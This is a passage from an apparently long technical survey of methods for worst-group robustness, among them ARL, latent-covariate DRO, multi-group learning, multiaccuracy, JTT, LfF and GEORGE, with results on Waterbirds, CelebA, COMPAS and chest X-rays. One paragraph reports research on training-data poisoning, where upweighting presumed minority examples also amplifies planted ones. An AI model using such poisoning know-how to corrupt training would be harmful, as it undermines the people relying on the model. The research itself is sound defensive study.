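Part of ARL's gain on Adult probably comes from rebalancing the classes. Only 23% of the people are high earners, and the adversary gave all of them high weights, including those whom the learner classified correctly. When Lahoti and colleagues gave the adversary race and sex but not the class label, the AUC for Black women was 0.879, hardly better than with ERM. Adding the class label raised it to 0.907. The pattern was similar when fixed weights replaced the adversary. Weighting people by the rarity of their race and sex gave 0.883, and including the class as well gave 0.932. A baseline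 that rebalanced only the classes would help to show how much of the gain comes from class balance.

### When the features do not reveal the domain

ARL cannot target a domain that is unrelated to the features and the class label. Lahoti and colleagues tested for such a relationship by training a linear model to predict race and sex from the other data. Its accuracy for race was 90% on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS. They give the low COMPAS figure as one reason ARL did not help there, and they also suspect errors in that dataset's recorded outcomes.

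Two facts weaken this evidence. In a dataset that is 90% white, answering "White" for everybody is 90% accurate without using any feature. The figures for sex, which were 84% on Adult, 58% on LSAC and 78% on COMPAS, also do not follow the same pattern, because sex was easier to recognise on COMPAS than on LSAC, where ARL did help.

Lahoti and colleagues also flipped some of the labels in Adult at random and measured the AUC for women. ARL and DRO with $\alpha=0.2$ performed about equally well until 20% of the labels were wrong, and beyond that DRO became much worse, though ARL declined too. Although the flips were random, the adversary's inputs include the recorded class, so it can learn to raise the weight of people whose features suggest a low income but whose record shows a high one. Many of these people are mislabelled. An adversary with a rich enough family of functions of $x$ and $y$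 could identify every mistake the learner makes.

### Averaging the loss before taking the tail

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) remove this possibility by defining domains without the class label. Their domains are distributions $Q$ over inputs that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population's inputs. They assume that the probability of each label given the input is the same in every domain. The risk of a domain then depends only on which inputs it contains and on the conditional risk $\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X=x]$, the expected loss for people with input $x$. The highest risk over all allowed domains is the CVaR of $\mu(X)$. This is the bound that Li and colleagues calculate for a finished model when the set of attributes is the whole input. Duchi and colleagues minimise it during training.

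The effect of averaging first is clearest with label noise. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at every input, and a classifier predicts the more common label at each input. Its error rate is 10%, and no classifier can do better. With the zero-one loss and $\alpha=0.1$, ordinary CVaR is 1.0, because the worst tenth of the population consists entirely of errors. But $\mu(x)$ is 0.1 for every input, so the worst-case conditional risk is 0.1.

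Averaging can also change which model looks better. In the earlier example, the first model had errors of 4% on a large domain and 40% on a domain that makes up 5% of the population, while the second had errors of 6% and 10%. Ordinary CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ slightly favoured the first. If the input reveals the domain, and errors are equally likely at every input within a domain, the CVaR of the conditional risk favours the second, at 0.08 against 0.22 for the first. Hu and colleagues' result that worst-case zero-one risk ranks models by average error does not apply to this measure.

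The gain disappears if the input fully determines the correct answer, because each $\mu(x)$ is then the loss at $x$ and averaging changes nothing. Many photographs are close to this case, since a clear picture of a waterbird leaves little doubt about the class.

### Smoothness in place of repeated labels

The data contain losses, not conditional risks. If several people label the same input, averaging the losses over their labels estimates the conditional risk $\mu(x)$. Duchi and colleagues did this in a word-similarity test in which 13 people had rated each pair of words. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}$. This averaging is not possible for a defendant, who has only one recorded outcome.

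To see why single outcomes are a problem, take the dual formula for CVaR with $\mu(X)$ as the loss, and rewrite its expectation as a search over functions $h$ of the input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]=\sup_{h:\,\mathcal X\to[0,1]}\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\ell-\eta)\big].$$

The function $h$ selects people much as ARL's adversary does, but it cannot use the class label, so it must assign the same value to everyone with the same input. This does not restrict $h$ in a sample where each input occurs only once, because $h$ can then select exactly the people with losses above $\eta$, and the result is ordinary CVaR.

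Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that similar inputs have similar conditional risks, or more precisely that

$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. (They assume the same of the loss itself.) This lets them require that $h$ also change gradually. The training procedure can then move loss between examples at a cost that grows with distance, and only what remains above $\eta$ counts. A high loss surrounded by low ones mostly disappears, while a cluster of high losses remains. As the constant goes to infinity the method turns into DRO on the individual losses, and at zero it turns into ERM. For a tractable upper bound they also replace the mean excess over $\eta$ with its root mean square, as in the chi-square method.

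The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With $d$ features and $n$ examples, the bound on the excess worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, so with ten features, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as much data. Simulations with 50 features were more encouraging. The method did worse than DRO on individual losses at 100 examples, but better than both DRO and ERM above 1,000.

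On COMPAS, Duchi and colleagues fitted linear models with $\alpha=0.4$ and compared people with and without each of seven attributes, such as being Black, female or young. For each attribute, they averaged the worse group's error over 100 divisions into training and test data. ERM's errors ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. DRO on individual losses raised them by 1.2 to 10.9 points, depending on the version. With the smaller of two smoothness constants, the new method's errors were 1.1 to 2.6 points lower than ERM's for six attributes and 0.4 points higher for the seventh, being young. The models used the demographic attributes as features, which a developer often cannot do.

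Training is also computationally demanding. Li and colleagues point out that each gradient step requires solving a problem with $n^2$ variables, which is 100 million for 10,000 examples. They add that this kind of training is unsuitable for deep networks, which can overfit their training data. Evaluating a finished model is easier. They fit a second model to predict the loss from the chosen attributes, then use separate data to correct for the second model's errors. The corrected estimate amounts to the mean actual loss of the $\alpha$ share of people with the highest predicted losses. Its error can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proposes a similar estimator, but Li and colleagues argue that its correction is wrong.

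### When the same input has different outcomes

The assumption that labels depend on the input in the same way in every domain is plausible if annotators produce the labels by looking at the input. It is doubtful for reoffending, which also depends on unrecorded circumstances such as income and location.

The worst-case conditional risk can be far too low if people with the same features have different outcome rates in different domains. Suppose everybody has the same recorded features. Domain A contains 80% of people, of whom 10% reoffend, and domain B contains the other 20%, of whom 90% reoffend. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has an error of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. Because there is only one input, the conditional risk and its CVaR for any $\alpha$ are both 0.26, although the error on domain B is 90%. Ordinary CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 1.0, which is a loose but valid upper bound.

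Duchi and colleagues handle such cases by assuming that knowing the unrecorded circumstances $C$, as well as the input, never changes the expected loss by more than $\delta$. The risk of any allowed domain is then at most the CVaR of the conditional risk plus $\delta$. In the example $\delta$ is 0.64, which gives the correct value of 0.90. Their modified training procedure approaches DRO on individual losses as $\delta$ grows. Since $C$ is unrecorded, the developer has to choose $\delta$ from outside knowledge.

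Using the class label helps ARL in this example because its adversary could raise the weight of everyone who reoffended, and 69% of those people belong to domain B. A domain defined by both input and class can capture differences in outcomes, but also mislabelled records.

### Guarantees for every set in a chosen family

ARL offers no guarantee that its adversary finds the worst identifiable set. Multi-group learning does provide guarantees, for every set in a family that the developer specifies in advance. The sets depend only on the input, may overlap, and can be too numerous to list. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) defines the goal for a family $\mathcal G$ of sets and a class $\mathcal H$ of models. With high probability, the learned predictor $f$ must satisfy

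$$R_g(f)\le\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R_g(h)+\varepsilon$$

for every $g$ in $\mathcal G$ that makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. The best model $h$ may differ from set to set, but a single predictor has to compete with all of them. It may combine several models from $\mathcal H$, for example in a list of rules.

If the family contains all the real domains and none is smaller than $\gamma$, this also keeps $R_{\max}(f)$ within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-domain risk in $\mathcal H$. This follows because, on every domain, the risk of $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best model for that domain. The developer gets this guarantee without domain labels, but it only compares $f$ with other models in $\mathcal H$. If no model in $\mathcal H$ is accurate on some domain, $f$ may be inaccurate there too.

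### What a larger family costs

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, gives the cost of the family in data. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of sets or classifiers can divide in every possible way. If $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the dimensions of the two classes, learning needs about

$$\frac{d_G+d_H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, up to logarithmic factors. Under mild conditions on the classes, no learner can do with fewer, however much computing time it has. A million sets have a VC dimension below 20, so a long list of candidate domains can be cheap. But if the family contains every set of a continuous input space, $d_G$ is infinite and no finite sample is enough.

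In this formula, $\varepsilon$ limits the excess risk multiplied by the set's share. To limit the excess risk itself on all sets of share at least $\gamma$, Okoroafor's general algorithm needs $1/\gamma^2$ times as many examples, or 400 times for a share of 5%. The factor drops to $1/\gamma$, or 20 for the same share, if each input belongs to a limited number $k$ of sets that the algorithm can list. The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of $k$. For sets defined by people's values on any subset of four attributes, $k$ is 16.

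The general algorithm can also be slow, because it repeatedly searches for the best pair of a set and a model. Okoroafor proves that this joint search can be intractable (NP-hard) even when finding the best set or the best model alone is easy. An earlier method that also searched over pairs needed about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, a hundred times more than the general algorithm at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

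The amount of data needed falls to about $1/\varepsilon$ when each set has a model that makes no errors on it, the case studied in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026). Ten per cent label noise would violate this condition. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) starts from the same condition and extends its guarantees to data that violate it.

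### Multiaccuracy

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, correct a finished model instead of training a new one. Their condition concerns bias. For a family $\mathcal C$ of functions with values between −1 and 1, the predicted probability $f(x)$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }c\in\mathcal C.$$

If $\mathcal C$ contains a function that is 1 on a set and 0 elsewhere, and its negative, the average prediction on that set is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the set's share. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a share of 5%, the bound is 20 percentage points.

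Low bias does not imply low error. If half the people in a set are positive cases, predicting 0.5 for everyone in it has no bias but does not distinguish the positive cases from the rest. Kim and colleagues therefore also prove that the error on a set containing at least a share $\gamma$ of the population is at most $2(\varepsilon+\tau)/\gamma$ if some function in $\mathcal C$ is within $\tau$, on average, of a function that gives the correct answers on the set (coded as −1 and 1) and is 0 elsewhere. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\tau=0.002$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the bound is 12%.

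Their algorithm needs a small set of examples with class labels. A simple auditor, such as ridge regression or a decision tree, is trained to predict the model's errors from the features. If it succeeds by more than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm adjusts the model's predictions to reduce these errors, and it repeats this on fresh data until the auditor no longer succeeds. The auditor also searches separately among the people whom the original model classified as positive and as negative, which helps to protect sets on which the model was already accurate. In tests on recognising gender in photographs, predicting income and a partly simulated diagnosis task, accuracy rose for minority groups even though the algorithm did not receive group membership as a feature. The procedure eventually overfits if the auditor is too expressive, as ARL can if its adversary is too powerful.

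A stricter condition, multicalibration, also requires predictions to be right on average among people who receive the same prediction. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound on the data this needs. One term does not depend on the family, and the other is proportional to $\log|\mathcal G|/\varepsilon^2$, so going from a hundred sets to ten thousand only doubles the second term. A small family still needs the rest of the data, because *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves its lower bound with a family whose size grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

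In practice the family may contain only an approximation of the real domain. Suppose the domain makes up 5% of the population, and the family contains a set that makes up 6% and includes the whole domain. If the error on this set is 10%, the error on the domain is at most 0.6/5, or 12%. If the set includes only four fifths of the domain, the model could be wrong on all of the remaining fifth, and the limit rises to 32%.

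## Birds on the wrong background: using a first model's mistakes as domain labels

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. It would misclassify the roughly 240 images whose background does not match the bird, which form the two smallest domains. Finding a model's mistakes requires only class labels, so a developer could collect these images without domain labels and give them more weight when training a second model.

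Several methods assume that an ordinary network trained with ERM goes through a similar stage, learning the spurious feature first. If so, a briefly trained model makes most of its mistakes on mismatched examples, meaning those where that feature points to the wrong class.

### Why a network may learn the background first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tracked the training loss on datasets in which a spurious feature predicts the class of nearly every example. When that feature was easier to learn than the class itself, the loss on examples that fit the pattern quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell. When the spurious feature was harder to learn, as in a test that swapped the roles of digit and colour, the two losses were almost the same and accuracy hardly suffered.

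*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this order in a simplified model of very wide networks. Let the spurious feature have strength $\beta_s$ and agree with the class in a share $p$ of the examples. Let the core feature, such as the shape of the bird, have strength $\beta_c$. The network at first learns the spurious feature faster if

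$$\beta_s(2p-1)>\beta_c.$$

At $p=0.95$ the background only has to be about 11% stronger than the bird. At $p=0.6$ it has to be five times as strong.

Learning the spurious feature also delays learning of the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) analyses a network that already predicts the class as well as the spurious feature allows. The gradient for the core feature is then only $4p(1-p)$ times what it would be without the correlation, or 19% at $p=0.95$. The network therefore relies mainly on the background for a while, and a developer can stop training during that period.

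A briefly trained model is still not a perfect background detector. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) assumes that its prediction follows the spurious feature with probability $1-\varepsilon$. It then errs on a mismatched example with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and on any other with probability $\varepsilon$. If mismatched examples make up a share $\pi$ of the data, Bayes' theorem gives their share among the mistakes:

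$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\pi}{(1-\varepsilon)\pi+\varepsilon(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi=5\%$, this is 84% for $\varepsilon=1\%$, 50% for $\varepsilon=5\%$ and 17% for $\varepsilon=20\%$. Even a low rate of other errors lowers this percentage considerably, because matching examples are so much more common.

### Just Train Twice

The simplest method of this kind comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT):

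1. Train a model with ERM for only $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of these examples $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM, and use only this one.

With $\lambda=1$ the method is ordinary ERM. Liu and colleagues chose the $T$ and $\lambda$ that gave the highest worst-domain accuracy on a validation set with domain labels. These were $T=60$ epochs and $\lambda=100$ on Waterbirds, and $T=1$ epoch and $\lambda=50$ on CelebA.

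Suppose a training set has the proportions of Waterbirds, with 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images, or 1.2%. Suppose also that the first model misclassifies 200 images, including 50 of these 56, and that $\lambda=50$. The new training set contains 200 × 50 = 10,000 copies of the misclassified images and the 4,595 other images. Waterbirds on land account for 50 × 50 + 6 = 2,506 of the 14,595, or 17%.

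The gain depends on how many of the 200 mistakes fall on the minority:

| Minority images among the 200 mistakes | Minority share of the new training set |
|---|---|
| 50 | 17.2% |
| 20 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 0.4% |

Two hundred images drawn at random would include two or three from the minority, and repeating them would barely change the minority's share of the training set. If the first model's mistakes include fewer minority images than that, JTT reduces the minority's share. A larger $\lambda$ can raise the minority's share of the new set only as far as its share of the mistakes, which is 25% in the first row.

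### Learning from Failure

The earlier method of Nam and colleagues, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains two networks at the same time and makes the first one rely on the easy feature as much as possible. If $p_y$ is the probability that this network gives to the correct class, its loss is

$$\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

The gradient of this loss is $p_y^{\,q}$ times the gradient of the usual logarithmic loss. With $q=0.5$, an example keeps 90% of its usual gradient if the network assigns probability 0.81 to the correct label, and 20% if it assigns 0.04. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already classifies well, which strengthens its early reliance on the background.

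The second network uses the ordinary loss but weights each example by its relative difficulty,

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the logarithmic losses of the first (biased) and second (debiased) network. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.7 on two images early in training. If the first has a loss of 0.1 on a landbird on land and 2.8 on a waterbird on land, the weights are 0.125 and 0.8. Unlike JTT's fixed list of mistakes, these weights are graded and change at every step.

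LfF needs its first network to be deliberately biased. Nam and colleagues trained it on small photographs in which 99% of each class had the same type of image corruption, such as a particular kind of noise. On test images where corruption was unrelated to class, LfF reached 41.4% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for ordinary training. When the first network used the ordinary loss instead, LfF reached only 25.2%. They explain that an ordinary network also learns part of the real task, so its losses no longer separate the mismatched examples well. JTT uses an ordinary loss in its first model, but limits this problem by stopping training early.

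### Accuracy on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-domain accuracy, in per cent. Only group DRO had domain labels for the training data.

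| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.6 / 57.4 | 82.4 / 67.9 |
| CVaR | 96.0 / 75.9 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 82.0 / 68.0 |
| LfF | 91.2 / 78.0 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 80.8 / 70.2 |
| JTT | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 78.6 / 72.6 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 88.9 / 69.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

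On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-domain accuracy between ERM and group DRO, from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. These scores depend on having domain labels in the validation set. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports that JTT scores below ERM on three of the four datasets when neither the training nor the validation data have domain labels.

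JTT outperforms CVaR even though both methods give extra weight to examples with high losses. CVaR chooses those examples afresh at every step, while JTT chooses them once. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's mistakes, but their share of CVaR's worst tail fluctuated between 1% and 10%. Liu and colleagues also tried renewing JTT's list of mistakes during the second training. Worst-domain accuracy was 77.1% with a new list every 10 epochs and 72.1% with one every 20. Frequent changes seem to be the problem, since a new list every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly more than the fixed list. Their conclusion that a fixed list is critical on this dataset is therefore too strong.

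### What the mistakes contained

Liu and colleagues checked the mistakes against the benchmarks' domain labels afterwards. The table covers the domain on which ERM is least accurate.

| Dataset | Its share of the training data | Its share of the mistakes | Part of it among the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |
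| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |

The first model misclassified most of the worst domain in every dataset, but at least four fifths of its mistakes were in other domains. On MultiNLI, the worst domain was only about twice as common among the mistakes as in the data, and JTT closed the smallest part of the gap there. The Waterbirds figures are close to those in the invented example. They imply about 260 mistakes, and with $\lambda=100$ the share of waterbirds on land rises to about 16%.

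Many of the other mistakes do not fit the assumption about spurious features. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the mistakes as in the data, although their background points to the right class. Since they are a large domain, they accounted for about half of all mistakes. On CelebA, about three quarters of the mistakes were blond women, who also fit the correlation between gender and hair colour. Liu and colleagues suggest class imbalance as the reason, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the bird images and blond people 15% of the CelebA images.

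CivilComments is the extreme case. For every one of the eight identities, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common among the mistakes as in the data, and non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. With the 96.9% figure in the table, this means that the first model classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so its mistakes were essentially the toxic class and contained almost no information about identities. JTT's best result relative to group DRO therefore comes from repeating the rarer class, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

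Two further experiments support this reading. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list of mistakes lowered worst-domain accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also used the true domain labels to give extra weight to all mismatched examples and to nothing else. This reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT. Perfect knowledge of where the spurious feature fails was thus worth less than a noisy list that also corrected the class balance. (A developer with true domain labels could do better by weighting each domain separately.)

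### When the mistakes mark the wrong examples

Wrong labels cause the most damage. Suppose 10% of the labels in the invented example are wrong and the first model misclassifies all of these images. That adds about 480 mistakes to the 200. With $\lambda=50$, mislabelled images then make up 63% of the new training set, and the minority's share falls from 17% to under 7%.

Jo and colleagues measured the effect of label noise on a more recent method, AFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network and gives extra weight to examples with high losses. Its worst-domain accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% with the original labels to 58.7% when 10% of them were flipped, and to 52.9% at 30%. LfF can fail at much lower noise. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports that, in a test on coloured digits with 1% random labels, LfF's training collapsed after a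 few iterations and did not recover, while the other methods in the comparison trained without collapsing.

Some of the examples the first model gets wrong may be corrupted ones that an attacker planted in the training data, an attack known as poisoning. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that methods which amplify presumed minority examples also amplify the planted ones, in one case raising the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defences against poisoning use similar signs to decide which examples to delete, so they delete minority examples too. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve this conflict.

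The assumption can also fail with perfect labels, if the network does not learn the spurious feature first. Qiu and colleagues tested this on strings of 1s and −1s, where they could set how hard each feature was to learn. In one design, each feature was the product of several entries, and longer products were harder to learn. When the spurious feature was a much shorter product than the core feature, the network learned it well before the core feature, and JTT found the minority. In the other design, each feature was built from a sum of products of increasing length. The network learned such features piece by piece, so it made progress on both at once. JTT's guessed minority then overlapped poorly with the true one, and repeating the guessed examples did not raise worst-domain accuracy. The same happened with images made by joining two pictures, when both the spurious and the core picture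 were hard to classify.

They measured overlap by the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either, and it stayed below 0.5 in the failed cases. A low score alone does not prove much, because on Waterbirds JTT's mistakes and the mismatched images score only about 0.3 by the figures above, yet accuracy rose by 14 points. The stronger evidence is that accuracy did not improve in the failed cases. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks favour such methods because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. A developer who does not know the spurious feature cannot easily tell whether their own data are like this.

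If the first model fits its training set perfectly, JTT's list of mistakes is empty and the second model is an ordinary ERM model. Stopping the first training too early is also a problem, because the mistakes are less informative. When Liu and colleagues varied the first training on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs, worst-domain accuracy was higher between 40 and 60 epochs than before or after.

### Mistake-based domains in 2025 and 2026

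Newer methods score higher than JTT and LfF. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, JTT reaches 83.8% on Waterbirds, while the best method that uses domain labels only for validation reaches 90.9%. That is close to the 91.2% that Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* for training with domain labels.

Some recent work keeps the biased first model and improves it. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses a first model that relies more heavily on spurious features than an ERM model does, and identifies the minority with higher precision and recall than ERM's mistakes do. This agrees with Nam and colleagues' finding that LfF needs a deliberately biased network.

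Other methods use a signal other than the first model's mistakes. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proposed grouping examples by the network's early outputs, but Qiu and colleagues found that this had the same low overlap as JTT on their harder datasets. *ProME* (2026) compares each example's internal representation with a typical one for each class, and treats examples as mismatched if they are not clearly closer to that of their own class. This method too depends on an assumption about the features, because its supporting proposition requires the core and spurious parts of the representation to be sufficiently distinguishable.

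*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) covers the case where the first model makes no training errors. It flags images by how a fully trained model responds to small changes in the input. The method flagged about twice as many images as are in the true minority, but retraining still raised worst-domain accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The proposed explanation is that extra weight on a correctly classified majority image does little harm, which would also explain how JTT can work when four fifths of its list lie outside the worst domain. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single run on one dataset, with no comparison to other methods.

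*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* also uses the first model's errors, but grades them by size. It holds out a fifth of the training data, because a model that fits the rest perfectly can still make mistakes there. If the model gives probability $p_y$ to the correct class of a held-out example, the example gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p_y)}$, so no example can weigh more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as much as another, however high its loss. The method finds the few directions in which the representations of the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the model's outputs only along those directions. Without domain labels in either the training or the validation data, it reached a worst-domain accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. Correcting the whole last layer with the same weights gave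 only 82.0% on Waterbirds, so the restriction accounts for a good part of the gain there. The paper lists noisy or poisoned labels as a limitation.

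## Chest X-rays with hidden subclasses: recovering domains by clustering

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be fatal without treatment. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that a pneumothorax classifier performed much better on X-rays with a drain than on those without. It was therefore less reliable for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

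The classifier was an existing network for CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Cases with a drain made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so they dominated the overall figure. (If all three AUCs used the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The comparisons must therefore have differed in some detail.)

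Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled subclasses on which the model performs differently. Each domain is then a subclass of a single class.

### Three ways to find the subclasses

A radiologist found the drain problem by reviewing the classifier's mistakes. She or he noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had one. Reviewing errors takes less work than labelling every conceivable subclass, but the reviewer has to recognise the pattern, which is difficult if the subclass is rare.

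Experts can also define the subclasses in advance and label the test set with them, though this cannot reveal a subclass they did not think of. On a set of hip X-rays, a classifier detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. On MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Part of that difference may come from wrong labels, because the original annotators had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

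The third method is clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the network's internal features for all test images of one class and applied k-means, which divides points into $k$ groups around $k$ centres. For each $k$ from 2 to 5, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. For pneumothorax, 84% of the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster. On MURA, the proportions of known subclasses hardly differed between the two clusters. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

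### GEORGE: clusters as domains for group DRO

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned clustering into a training method called GEORGE:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary class labels.
2. Take its features for each example (the activations of the last layer before the output) and reduce them to one or two dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
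4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as domains.

The clustering step tries 2 to 10 clusters per class and keeps the number with the highest silhouette score. If an example's average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small clusters, including those formed by rare domains with low accuracy. When the features have two dimensions, GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five, and keeps a piece as a separate cluster if it is large enough and the split raises its silhouette score. Too many clusters can reduce worst-domain accuracy, which was 96.3% with five clusters per class and 90.8% with a hundred in a test on handwritten digits that used a fixed number of clusters.

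The experiments used four datasets. In the altered digit data, the task is to tell digits below five from the rest, and Sohoni and colleagues removed 95% of the 8s to create a rare domain. ISIC contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. Benign images without a patch and benign lesions that a doctor had sent for laboratory examination (histopathology) form two harder domains. The table gives worst-domain accuracy in per cent, except for ISIC, where it gives the AUC on each of these two domains, multiplied by 100.

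| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| Altered digits | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 |
| ISIC, no patch | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| ISIC, histopathology | 87.5 | 87.6 |

With true domain labels, group DRO reached 96.8% on the digits and 89.3% on CelebA. On ISIC, even the true labels did not help. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that the difficult domains in ISIC are inherently hard, since group DRO with the true patch labels could not significantly reduce even the training loss on images without a patch. Retraining with GEORGE brought no clear benefit on ISIC and lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.927.

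The ISIC clusters were still useful for measurement. In 70% of runs, histopathology cases made up at least 77% of one cluster and less than 7% of each of the others. A developer who inspected that cluster could have found a group of lesions that was much harder to classify than the overall AUC of 0.957 suggested.

The 13-point gain over ERM on CelebA does not show that GEORGE's clusters were good, because GEORGE performed poorly there even compared with group DRO on the two classes alone, or on random groups within each class. Replacing the ERM features with those of a network pretrained on a very large image collection raised worst-domain accuracy to 87.3%, close to the result with true domain labels. But the pretrained features gave worse results on the other three datasets. They also had a lower silhouette score than the ERM features on CelebA, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have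 rejected them. Sohoni and colleagues could tell that the pretrained features were better on CelebA only because the benchmark has domain labels.

### What a wrong assignment costs

Let $P$ be the distribution of examples in a true domain and $Q$ the distribution in the inferred domain, with densities $p$ and $q$. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event:

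$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\int(p-q)_+\,dz.$$

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the difference in risk satisfies

$$R_P-R_Q=\int\ell\,(p-q)\,dz\;\le\;\int\ell\,(p-q)_+\,dz\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so $|R_P-R_Q|\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

Suppose an inferred domain and the true domain each have 100 people and share 80 of them, so the total variation distance between them is 0.2. If the model errs on 10% of the inferred domain, its error on the true domain can be anywhere from 0 to 30%. It is 0 if all ten errors fall on the 20 people who do not belong and the model is right about the 20 true members whom the algorithm put elsewhere. It is 30% if all ten errors fall on the 80 shared people and the model is wrong about all 20 missed members.

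Now suppose the true domain has 160 people. The inferred domain is still 20% wrong, but it includes only half of the true domain. The distance rises to 0.5, and the error on the true domain could be as high as (10 + 80)/160, or 56%. In general, if precision is the share of the inferred domain that belongs to the true one, and recall is the share of the true domain that the inferred one includes, then

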